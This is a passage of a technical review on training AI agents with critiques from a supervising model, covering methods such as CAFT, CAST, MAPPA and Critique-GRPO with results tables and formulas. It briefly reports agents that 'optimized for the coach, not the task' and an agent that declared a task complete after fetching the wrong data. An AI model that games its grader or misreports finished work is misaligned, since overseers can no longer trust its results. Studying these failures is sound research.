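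In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to show the chief the answer while a model is in use. One model tried a problem up to ten times, and a chief (a "teacher") commented after each failure. On puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages, giving the chief the answer raised the share of problems solved from 19.5% to 46.3%. The benefit was much smaller on olympiad mathematics, where a full written solution helped no more than the answer alone. It was smaller still on programming problems, where the chief already saw the results of running the code. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that privileged information, such as the answer, helps when the chief would otherwise struggle to work out the correction.

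They also used another model to check the chiefs' replies for leaked answers, and it found leaks in at most 5% of them. But one problem could receive nine replies, so even at that rate the chiefs could have revealed the answers to a fair number of the hardest problems.

Zeng and colleagues provide evidence from their training method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT). The subordinate agent (a "student") attempts each training task 16 times. The chief (an "expert"), Gemma 4 31B, labels every turn as correct or incorrect. For each incorrect turn, it writes a one-sentence critique and the action the agent should have taken. Fine-tuning teaches the agent to write both.

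In the customer-service tasks, taken from the τ²-Bench benchmark, the agent deals with a simulated airline or retail customer under a written policy. The chief sees the task's reference actions, the grading criteria, the customer's hidden instructions and sometimes part of the database. Zeng and colleagues had the chief label the same trajectories again without this information. They also replaced its detailed instructions, which described the kinds of mistakes to look for, with a request to say only whether each step was a mistake and whether it mattered. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each trained agent completed.

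| Chief's instructions | Privileged information | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Yes | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
| Detailed | No | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| Minimal | Yes | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| Minimal | No | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 |
| Agent before training | | 24.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 |

With detailed instructions, removing the privileged information lowered scores by 7.5 points on average. Simplifying the instructions while keeping the information lowered them by only 2.7 points. The chief had the shop's or airline's policy in every version, so the experiment does not suggest that it can do without guidelines. The privileged information included both the right answers and facts from the database, and either could explain the 7.5-point drop. Even without the privileged information, training raised the three agents' scores by an average of 7.3 points.

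#### When the chief knows too much

A chief that knows the answer may recommend something the agent could not have known to do. In the refund case, a chief that has read the order record might say that the agent should have offered store credit. But the agent had not opened the record, so the correct step at that point was to look up the order. Training it to answer such messages with an offer of store credit would teach it to refuse refunds without checking, including to customers who were entitled to one.

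*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of research on training with privileged information, calls this problem the imitation gap. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives an example involving a music app. Training taught an agent to act as confidently as it did when an instruction named the data it needed, even when it lacked that knowledge. Without the instruction, the trained agent still logged in, processed some data and declared the task complete, but it had fetched playlists when the task called for recommendations.

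According to *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), an earlier study found that a model can absorb privileged information when it is a rule shared by many tasks, but not when it is the answer to a single problem. This favours critiques that cite a policy clause over those that only supply the right action. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) makes this a requirement for a system that judges research proposals. Its chief (a "teacher") can use later experiments and citations to find out why a judgement was wrong, but may only propose general rules that can be applied using the proposal alone. In Zeng and colleagues' shopping tasks, the chief similarly knows the target product but must justify each criticism from the customer's request and what is on the screen.

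### Training the agent to write the critique

Most methods that learn from corrections delete the agent's mistake and put the right action in its place. CAFT keeps the mistake. Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the interaction before turn *t*, *a<sub>t</sub>* the agent's action, *c<sub>t</sub>* the chief's critique and *ã<sub>t</sub>* the corrected action. The label *z<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the chief judged the action correct and 0 if not. Each turn becomes a training example with a context *q<sub>t</sub>*, which the agent reads, and a target *y<sub>t</sub>*, which it learns to write:

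$$\text{If } z_t = 1: \qquad q_t = h_t, \qquad y_t = a_t$$

$$\text{If } z_t = 0: \qquad q_t = h_t \circ a_t \circ \rho, \qquad y_t = c_t \circ \tilde{a}_t$$

The symbol ∘ joins pieces of text in order, and ρ is a fixed message saying that the last action was a mistake and asking the agent to explain and correct it. In the refund case, the context would be the conversation, the $80 refund and this message. The target would be a sentence such as "I issued a refund without checking the delivery date", followed by the command that looks up the order.

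After a correct turn, the agent learns to repeat what it did. These examples count for a tenth as much as the others, but when Zeng and colleagues left them out, the Nemotron agent's score on customer service fell from 60.3% to 53.2%.

The trained agent receives no critiques at inference, and nobody asks it to review its own work, so any improvement has to come from taking better actions in the first place.

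#### Five versions in eight settings

Zeng and colleagues compared five versions of each agent. The base version had no extra training. "Action distillation" removed the mistake from the context and trained on the corrected action. The other three kept the mistake and the message about it, and trained on the correction only, the critique only, or both. They tested four models on two kinds of task, for eight settings in total. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

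| Task and agent | Base | Action distillation | Correction only | Critique only | Full CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
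| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight settings, by 8.4 points on average. The gain was 27.3 points for Nemotron on shopping and averaged 5.6 points in the other seven settings. These gains reflect two changes, because full CAFT both keeps the mistake and adds the critique. The critique alone added about 7 points, based on a comparison of full CAFT with the correction-only version.

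Critique alone also beat correction alone in every setting, by 5.0 points on average, although the critique-only agents never trained on the corrected action as a target. One likely reason is that a critique often implies the correction. For example, "I skipped the required verification" makes it fairly clear what to do and gives a reason that applies to other customers. Zeng and colleagues have no theory of why critiques help. Part of full CAFT's advantage could come from more text to learn from at each mistake.

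The tests used 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping tasks, with 16 attempts at each, so chance could explain a gap of one or two points in a single setting. The consistent direction of the gaps across the eight settings is stronger evidence, although the settings are not independent because they share the same tasks and chief. In customer service, the chief model also played the customer and helped with the grading, so agents may have learned to suit that particular model. The shopping results avoid this problem because the score depends on whether the purchased item meets the request.

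Gemma 4 31B was both chief and subordinate in two of the settings. Full CAFT scored 4.3 and 7.9 points higher than the base model, but only 2.7 and 1.4 points higher than action distillation. A model can therefore learn from critiques it wrote itself, at least when it had the answers while writing them. Zeng and colleagues did not test this model without the privileged information.

#### Copying the chief, and repeating the process

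Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller agents to imitate the chief's own attempts at the tasks. On shopping, the agents' success rates fell to between 15% and 19%, below those of the untrained agents, because they kept searching without buying anything. On customer service, imitation slightly outperformed CAFT for the two smaller Gemma models but did worse for Nemotron. An equal mixture of imitation and CAFT data gave the best results for those two Gemma models.

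A second round of CAFT, using new trajectories from the trained agents, raised all four models' shopping scores. On customer service, it raised the scores of the two smaller Gemma models but lowered those of Nemotron and Gemma 4 31B. In a trial with Nemotron on customer service, the CAFT-trained model was a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the base model or the imitation-trained one, by about 5 points.

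### What a useful critique contains

Two experiments tested which parts of a critique matter. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had models plan short sequences of commands in 50 small text games. When a command was impossible, ordinary code reported the failure and the model tried again, for up to four attempts in total. The feedback was not used in training.

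| Feedback after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, games won | Llama-3.1-8B, games won |
|---|---|---|
| The command is not allowed | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and allowed commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same, in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Most of the gain came from listing commands that would work. Saying where the plan failed added little, and prose did about as well as labelled fields. In such small games, a list of up to twelve allowed commands is a strong hint, so such a list may help less in tasks with more options.

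The other experiment, in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, varied what a model saw during training on mathematics. The chief identified the faulty paragraph, quoted the wrong sentence and suggested a short fix. The subordinate rewrote its solution using this critique and the correct answer, then learned to produce the rewrite without seeing either. Removing the answer lowered average accuracy by 0.85 points, and replacing both the critique and the answer with generic feedback lowered it by 1.46. Removing only the critique lowered it by 5.90 points and left the model below one trained without any rewriting. The researchers suspect that a model with only the answer learns to state answers without the reasoning that leads to them. Each version had a single training run, and differences under about half a point could be due to chance. The small drop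 with generic feedback suggests that a prompt to think again can provide much of the benefit on mathematics problems, where the model may already have the knowledge it needs, but a refund agent that doesn't know a shop's policy cannot work it out this way.

A structured critique of the refund might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Mistake: the $80 refund |
| Rule | Refund money only if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. After that, offer store credit. |
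| Evidence | The agent relied on the customer's "a couple of weeks ago" and did not look up the delivery date. |
| Correction | Look up the order before deciding on a refund. |
| Private note | Delivered 3 May, requested 20 June: 48 days |

A vague critique of the same step would be "The refund was not handled in line with company policy. Please be more careful." The agent cannot tell from this whether the problem was the amount, the timing or a missing confirmation. It might start refusing refunds more often, which would look careful but be unfair to other customers. Developers also cannot easily check the vague critique. With the structured one, they can confirm that the clause exists and that the agent never opened the order, and discard the critique if either claim is false.

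The private note is for developers only. If the delivery date were in the evidence field, a method like CAFT would train the agent to write down a date it had never seen, which would teach it to make up facts. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* describes a similar separation, in which the chief's private explanations are stored for analysis but never reach the model the chief corrects.

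The verdict field needs a bias towards approval. Zeng and colleagues told their chief to approve a step when in doubt, and to approve harmless variations on the reference actions. They also had it mark whether each step was critical to the outcome, because otherwise it labelled far too many steps as mistakes. They trained only on the critical steps.

The correction should be an action the agent can take immediately. Zeng and colleagues required the exact command or message after the word "Instead", so that it could go straight into a training example. When the chief can see that a step is wrong but doesn't know what would be right, it should leave the correction blank. Ray and Goyal recommend that a checker in this position report only what it knows.

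## Turning the chief's feedback into training

Developers have four main ways to train an agent on a chief's feedback, two based on imitation and two on rewards. To use imitation, they can train the agent only on the trajectories that the chief approves, or have the agent revise its work and then imitate the successful revisions. CAFT is a variant of imitation that trains an agent to write the critiques itself. To use rewards, developers can reward each action according to the chief's score, or let the agent retry with the critique in view and reinforce the better attempt.

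### Keeping the trajectories the chief approves

In the simplest method, the agent attempts each task several times, the chief reads the trajectories, and the developers fine-tune the agent on the ones it approves. If *D*<sup>+</sup> is the approved set, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = -\sum_{\tau \in D^+} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This makes each action in an approved trajectory τ more likely in the state where the agent took it. The formula leaves out rejected trajectories and the chief's reasons for its decisions, so the agent learns from neither.

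An early example is *Training Agents with Weakly Supervised Feedback from Large Language Models* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2024), in which small models learned to answer questions by calling software tools. In each round, the agent attempted each of 220 training questions five times, and the chief, a larger model called Yi-34B (the "critic" in the paper), rated every trajectory. The researchers fine-tuned the agent on the top-rated tenth of these trajectories, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat data to prevent overfitting, and repeated the process with the improved agent.

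On 95 held-out questions, accuracy rose from 10.5% to 47.5% for a Yi-6B agent and from 15.8% to 49.5% for a Llama2-13B agent. Yi-34B, which had helped to train both agents, scored 43.2%. It answered 41 questions correctly and the trained agents answered 45 and 47, a gap too small to show that they were better. Gong and colleagues did not train an agent on randomly chosen trajectories, so some of the gain may come from practice with the tools rather than from the chief's choices.

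People checked 100 of the chief's verdicts. The chief had approved 35 of the 36 successful trajectories but also 15 of the 64 failures, so 30% of its approvals were wrong. The researchers used only the top tenth to reduce this problem, but they do not report how many failures remained in that tenth.

This method needs only ordinary fine-tuning, and the chief has to read each trajectory only once. But it discards most of the agent's work and suits tasks that the agent already gets right some of the time. If the refund agent never looks up a delivery date, there is no good trajectory to keep.

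### Revising the work and imitating the result

A critique can help produce the missing example. The agent makes an attempt *y*<sub>0</sub> at a problem *x*, receives a critique *c*, and writes a revision *y*<sub>1</sub>. If the revision passes a check, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{revise}} = -\log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$$

The agent saw the critique when it wrote *y*<sub>1</sub>, but the formula contains only the original problem, so training teaches the agent to produce the better answer without the critique.

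Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, apply the idea to single actions in customer service. Their method has five steps:

1. Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, attempts 500 online-shop tasks five times each.
2. A group of language-model agents labels every action. They check whether it breaks the shop's policy, uses the wrong tool or contains made-up details, and an action is valid only if it passes all three checks. These agents can see privileged information about what the task requires.
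3. The labels train a smaller model, the chief (a "critic"), to write a reason and a verdict from only what the agent could know at that step.
4. Qwen3-32B repeats the tasks under this chief. If the chief accepts a proposed action, the software carries it out. If not, the agent reads the reason and proposes another action, so a rejected refund never reaches the shop's database.
5. The researchers keep the trajectories that completed the task and fine-tune agents with 4 or 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B) on them.

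The last step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAST}} = -\sum_{\tau \in B^+} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid \tilde{h}_t)$$

where *B*<sup>+</sup> is the set of successful trajectories, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action the chief finally accepted, and *h̃<sub>t</sub>* is the history of the task, including the chief's comments on earlier steps. An agent that later works without the chief sees no such comments, so its histories differ somewhat from those it trained on.

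In one test task, a customer wants to exchange a camera for the one with the most zoom and pay the difference by PayPal. The untrained 8B model found the right camera but exchanged it immediately, charged the customer's credit card, and only then asked for confirmation. It failed all four attempts. The trained 8B model described the new camera and the $170.68 price difference, waited for the customer to agree and name a payment method, and succeeded all four times.

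The table gives results for all the test tasks. In each cell, the first figure is the average success rate and the second is the percentage of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts. Only the retail domain was part of training.

| Agent | Retail (115 tasks) | Airline (50) | Telecom (18) | Telehealth (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.2 / 6.1 | 32.5 / 24.0 | 25.0 / 11.1 | 22.5 / 10.0 |
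| 4B, successful trajectories without critiques | 27.6 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 8.0 | 31.2 / 16.6 | 30.0 / 20.0 |
| 4B, CAST, chief absent | 26.1 / 16.5 | 19.0 / 12.0 | 26.4 / 16.7 | 33.8 / 30.0 |
| 4B, CAST, chief present | 28.3 / 9.6 | 27.5 / 10.0 | 29.2 / 16.7 | 28.8 / 20.0 |
| 8B, untrained | 14.1 / 5.2 | 13.5 / 8.0 | 31.9 / 5.6 | 32.5 / 20.0 |
| 8B, successful trajectories without critiques | 27.6 / 12.2 | 14.0 / 6.0 | 29.2 / 11.1 | 37.5 / 30.0 |
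| 8B, CAST, chief absent | 30.0 / 14.8 | 9.5 / 6.0 | 30.6 / 11.1 | 37.5 / 30.0 |
| 8B, CAST, chief present | 29.8 / 13.0 | 20.5 / 12.0 | 38.9 / 27.8 | 32.5 / 25.0 |

The best way to isolate the effect of the critiques is to compare CAST agents with agents trained on successful trajectories that no chief had reviewed. On retail tasks, CAST made agents more consistent. Working without the chief, the 4B CAST agent completed 19 tasks in all four attempts, compared with 14 for the 4B agent trained without critiques. For the 8B agents, the numbers were 17 and 14. The differences are small, and average success rates hardly changed.

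Keeping the chief present made the 4B agent less consistent, and it succeeded in all four attempts on only 11 retail tasks. This is possibly because the chief sometimes rejects a valid action, which gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. Training also hurt performance outside the retail domain, as the untrained 4B agent did better on airline tasks than every trained version.

The 8B agent seems to gain a lot from the chief on telecom tasks, although the rise from 11.1% to 27.8% is only from two tasks to five. Saeidi and colleagues also report identical results in all four domains for the 8B chief supervising the trained 8B agent and for the same chief supervising Qwen3-32B. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set is probably a copying error, and the 8B agent's results with the chief are unreliable.

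The method depends on a chief that rarely rejects valid actions. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 served as chief without special training, it rejected about two thirds of the valid actions, and Qwen3-32B's average success rate fell from 31.7% to 22.8%. The trained chiefs rejected 15% to 18% of valid actions. With the 4B chief, Qwen3-32B's success rate stayed about the same, at 31.8%, but the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts rose from 11.5% to 15.9%.

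CAST takes more work than filtering because it needs labels for thousands of actions, a trained chief, and a review of every action while the agent collects its examples. It suits work such as refunds, where an action is hard to undo but software can check at the end whether the task succeeded.

### Rewarding each action with the chief's score

Imitation gives every action in a successful trajectory equal weight. A chief can instead score each action, and reinforcement learning can use the scores as rewards. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) does this for teams of three agents with a method called MAPPA, which uses one of Google's Gemini models as the chief (called a "coach").

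One of the teams solves data-science tasks. A data engineer prepares the data, a modeller trains a model on it, and an analyst uses that model to make predictions. All three agents start as copies of Qwen3-4B, but each has its own weights during training. If the data engineer forgets to save the prepared test data, the analyst's program crashes two stages later. A reward based only on the outcome would penalise all three agents equally, even though the modeller did nothing wrong.

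The coach sees an agent's role, input, action and any output or error messages from its code, then scores the action from 0 to 10. Under the rules in its prompt, the data engineer is at fault if the test data is missing, the modeller if the model file is missing, and the analyst if both files exist and the program still fails. But the prompt's scoring guide conflicts with these rules. It gives only 2 or 3 points to code that "crashed due to upstream failures", so an analyst who did nothing wrong could still lose points.

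The coach also writes out its reasons, but training used only the numerical score. In one example, it gave a data engineer's work 6 out of 10 because the engineer had listed the columns to process before creating two new ones, so the software would silently drop the new columns.

#### From scores to training

The coach's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each action is then credited with its own score *r<sub>t</sub>* plus the scores of the same agent's later actions in that attempt:

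$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k$$

A small penalty, left out here, discourages the agent from drifting far from the original model. The totals are then normalized:

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{A_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the totals for all actions by all agents in the batch. Training makes actions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

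Suppose an agent makes two three-action attempts at a task. The attempts differ only in the first action, which scores 0.3 in attempt A and 0.9 in attempt B. If these six actions were the whole batch, the mean total would be 1.63 and the standard deviation 0.60.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A, score | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Attempt A, total | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Attempt A, normalized | 0.61 | 0.11 | −1.22 |
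| Attempt B, score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Attempt B, total | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Attempt B, normalized | 1.61 | 0.11 | −1.22 |

The better first action gets the larger value, 1.61 compared with 0.61. But the poor first action still gets a positive value, and the excellent last action gets a negative one, because early actions receive credit for everything that follows. This effect of position largely cancels out over many attempts, since it applies equally to every action the agent might have taken at that point, but it adds noise in a small batch. Summing also gives agents an incentive to take extra turns, because no score is below zero, so an extra turn can raise the total but never lower it.

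Many developers would use GRPO here, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Li, Ren and Yan rejected it because the later agents in a team do not start from the same point each time. The modeller, for instance, receives different files whenever the data engineer works differently.

#### Results in mathematics

In the mathematics team, one agent drafts a solution, another checks it by running code, and a third gives the final answer. The researchers trained the team on 512 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested it on 30 newer AIME problems and 32 from the slightly easier AMC. The team attempted each problem four times.

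| Test | Model | Before training | Best checkpoint | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% | 5.0 |
| AIME | Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 66.7% | 17.5 |
| AMC | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% | 17.2 |
| AMC | Qwen3-4B | 78.1% | 85.9% | 7.8 |

These gains are probably too high. Li, Ren and Yan tested the team after every four training steps, in runs of about 106 steps, and reported the best of the roughly 26 results on each test, which is likely to be a lucky one. Each result also comes from a single training run. They acknowledge both limitations. The smallest gain, 5.0 points, is six more right answers in 120 attempts.

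The only comparison is between the team before and after training. No team was trained on the final outcome alone, so the results cannot show that scoring each action works better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The coach also saw the right answer when it scored the last agent, so part of the reward was an ordinary outcome reward.

#### Results in data science, and the coach's bias

For data science, the researchers trained on 64 tasks and held out only six, of which four were classification tasks (predicting a category) and two were regression tasks (predicting a number). The success rate rose by 16.7 percentage points by epoch 11 (the eleventh pass through the training tasks), but then fell. These percentages are based on a small number of runs.

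| Successful runs | Before training | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Regression | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| All | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |

Li, Ren and Yan also report that prediction error on regression tasks fell by 41%. Most of this reduction comes from fewer failed runs, each of which they count as an error of 50%. Among successful runs, the error fell only from 9.8% to 9.5%.

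They suspect that the coach caused the later fall in classification. It gave higher scores to regression tasks throughout, and for the data engineer the gap grew from 1.15 points before training to 1.67 at epoch 21. Their post *How to train any multiagent systems end-to-end from AI feedback* says more definitely that the agents "optimized for the coach, not the task".

The evidence for this is weak. The fall in classification is only two runs, and the coach's gap for the analyst shrank from 1.80 to 0.77 over the same period. Regression runs also succeeded more often from the start, so they may have deserved higher scores. For the analyst, the prompt itself sets different score limits for the two kinds of task.

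It is also unclear how the bias would affect training. The agents cannot choose their tasks, and a bonus for every regression action, good or bad, does not favour one action over another. The bonus could do harm indirectly, because normalizing over the whole batch would leave most classification actions below the mean and make the updates for those tasks noisier. Developers could test this by normalizing regression and classification tasks separately.

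A training run on mathematics took 8 to 12 hours on eight high-end GPUs and made 3,000 to 10,000 calls to the coach, which cost an estimated $50 to $150 in total. The method suits long tasks where several agents share one outcome and where files or error messages show which agent caused a failure.

### Reinforcing the better attempt

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is widely used to train models on problems with a checkable answer. The model attempts a problem several times, each attempt earns a reward *R<sub>i</sub>* of 1 or 0, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average:

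$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)$$

If four attempts all fail, the average is 0 and so is every *A<sub>i</sub>*. The model learns nothing from the problems it finds hardest.

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques to fill this gap. When every attempt at a problem fails, a chief criticises each one and the model tries again with the critique in view. The researchers add some of the new attempts to the group, choosing correct ones first. With four failures and one correct revision, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.2, so the revision gets +0.8 and each failure gets −0.2. As with imitation, training makes the model more likely to produce the revision when given the original problem without the critique.

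A correct revision often contains steps that the model would hardly ever have written unaided. To help it learn them, Zhang and colleagues replace the probability *p* of each piece of text in a revision with

$$\rho = \frac{p}{p + \gamma}$$

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, for example, raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.02 increases ρ by about 0.076, whereas raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 increases ρ by only 0.001. Training therefore concentrates on the unfamiliar steps.

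#### How much the critique contributes

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks. GRPO reached 41.2% and Critique-GRPO 47.1%. Part of this gain did not depend on critiques, because removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model and making some other corrections raised accuracy to 42.7%. Adding critiques and one random revision raised it to 43.3%, choosing better revisions raised it to 44.0%, and emphasizing unfamiliar steps raised it to 47.1%.

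They also varied what the chief wrote. A chief that said only that the solution was incorrect gave 44.6%, and one that added the right answer gave 45.3%. A step-by-step critique gave 47.1%, or 46.0% when it was about three times as long. A second attempt with no explanation therefore produced nearly half of the step-by-step critique's gain over 42.7%. A full critique matters more on the hardest problems. Of those that a GRPO-trained model had failed in all four attempts, the model solved 7% after being told it was wrong and 55% after reading a step-by-step critique.

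The method increased training time for this model only slightly, from 240 to 245 GPU-hours, but these figures exclude the computation for GPT-4o, the chief, which ran on OpenAI's servers. The method suits problems that the agent usually fails, can solve with help, and can attempt again from the same starting point. Starting again is easy in mathematics, but in customer service it requires a simulated customer and a database that developers can reset.

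#### Making sure the first attempt improves

Rewarding an agent for both its first attempt and its retry may only teach it to use critiques well. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B as the subordinate and the much larger Qwen3-235B as its chief. Their own method trains the first attempt directly on the retry. Its update follows

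$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R(x, y_1) - b_0\right) \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)\right]$$

where *b*<sub>0</sub> is the average reward of the first attempts. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the change in weights that would make the retry *y*<sub>1</sub> more likely as a first answer. If one first attempt in four is right and all four retries are right, each retry gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. Subtracting the average of the retries instead would give zero, so the model would stop learning just when the critiques were working best.

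The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, with no critique available.

| Task | Untrained | Reinforcement learning without critiques | Rewarding both attempts | Training the first attempt on the retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| Binary-matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
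| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |

Rewarding both attempts improved the first attempt on only one of these four tasks. Training on the retry improved it on all four, though much less in mathematics than on the puzzles. Training on the retry also worked better than imitating only the correct retries, because imitation teaches the agent nothing from the retries that fail. Song and colleagues' method did worse when they replaced the critiques with the word "correct" or "incorrect". They had similar success with a second method, RLTF-FM, which adds predicting the chief's critique to ordinary reinforcement learning.

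#### Learning from a version of the agent that has seen the feedback

A related approach needs no retry. The agent writes an answer, and the same model, with the feedback *f* added to its prompt, works out how likely it would have been to write each next piece of text. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

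Here *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the answer so far and *D* measures how far apart the probabilities are. This gives the agent a signal at every word instead of one reward at the end. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents one such method, SDPO.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that an agent can get worse by copying a better-informed version of itself. Suppose three possible actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The agent chooses them 5%, 60% and 35% of the time, for an average reward of 0.35. With feedback it would choose them 60%, 1% and 39% of the time, for an average of 0.605. If the difference between the agent and its informed version is measured as in SDPO, a small idealised training step takes probability away from the middle action, because the informed version almost never chooses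 it. But about 78% of that probability goes to the worst action, so the average reward falls. This happens mainly because the agent already chose the worst action seven times as often as the best one.

With enough further steps, the agent would come close to the informed version in this simple case, but the early steps do harm. Agrawal and colleagues propose training the agent directly on what the informed version would choose. In the example, this would put about 93% of the probability on the best action.

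### How the methods compare

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is another method that calls on the chief only when every attempt fails. The chief writes one critique of the whole group, and the model makes a new set of attempts. If only some succeed, GRPO compares them with the ones that fail. If all succeed, the training compares them with the earlier failures. The researchers also reran several other methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using the same eight benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues.

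| Method | Average in the *Critique-GRPO* tests | Average in the *MulFeRL* tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.0 | 30.2 |
| Imitating correct first answers (RAFT) | 34.3 | 32.1 |
| Imitating correct first answers and revisions (CITL-FT) | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| GRPO, no critiques | 41.2 | 39.6 |
| SDPO | not tested | 38.8 |
| RLTF-FM | not tested | 39.1 |
| Critique-GRPO | 47.1 | 42.8 |
| MulFeRL | not tested | 46.3 |

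In both sets of tests, reinforcement learning without critiques beat both kinds of imitation, so on these problems the training method mattered more than whether a chief took part. Adding critiques to reinforcement learning did not always help, since SDPO and RLTF-FM scored slightly below GRPO. Each team's own method came first in its own tests, and Critique-GRPO's lead over GRPO was 5.9 points when its developers measured it but 3.3 points when others did.

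All of these methods had known answers to check against. A developer whose only check is the chief's approval would also train on some wrong answers, like the 30% of wrong approvals in Gong and colleagues' experiment. Neither set of tests included rewards for single actions, and mathematics problems with one final answer would be a poor test of such rewards. A fair comparison would need longer tasks, such as customer service, with the same chief and computing budget for every method.

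## Training the chief to give useful criticism

Most of the chiefs described so far were capable models that developers only prompted to criticise. A model that does a task well can still be a poor critic of another agent's attempt, and a poor critic can leave the agent worse off than no critic. Developers can instead train the chief, and their main choice is whether to reward it for judging the work correctly or for what the agent achieves after reading the critique.

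### Why prompting is often not enough

Some failures in a chief's criticism are crude. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) prompted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to supervise agents that fix software bugs. Only 43.4% of its critiques followed the required format, and 19.3% contained made-up commands. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures to verify the work. It also told the agent to run the test script.

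In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini calculate people's taxes and revise each answer on the advice of a chief (an "advisor"). Accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0% with an untrained chief and rose to 76.8% with a trained one. The test had only 25 tax problems, so these figures are rough.

Using a larger model as the chief does not reliably help. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) replaced small chiefs with larger ones on 1,000 writing tasks, keeping the draft and the revising agent the same. A judge rated the larger models' critiques more highly, but on average the agents followed them hardly any better and their revisions were only slightly better. Revisions did improve when a larger agent worked from the same critique.

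### Rewarding the right verdict

Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a chief (a "verifier") to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model released in November 2025. The usual reward for a correct final answer was of little use because many proof problems have no final answer to check, and even a right answer can rest on faulty reasoning.

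DeepSeekMath-V2 uses 17,503 contest problems that require proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of them on a three-level scale.

| Mark | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details |
| 0 | Fatal errors or critical gaps |

The chief reads the problem, the proof and this rubric, but no model solution. It summarises any faults and gives a mark *s′*. If the mathematician's mark was *s*, the reward is

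$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

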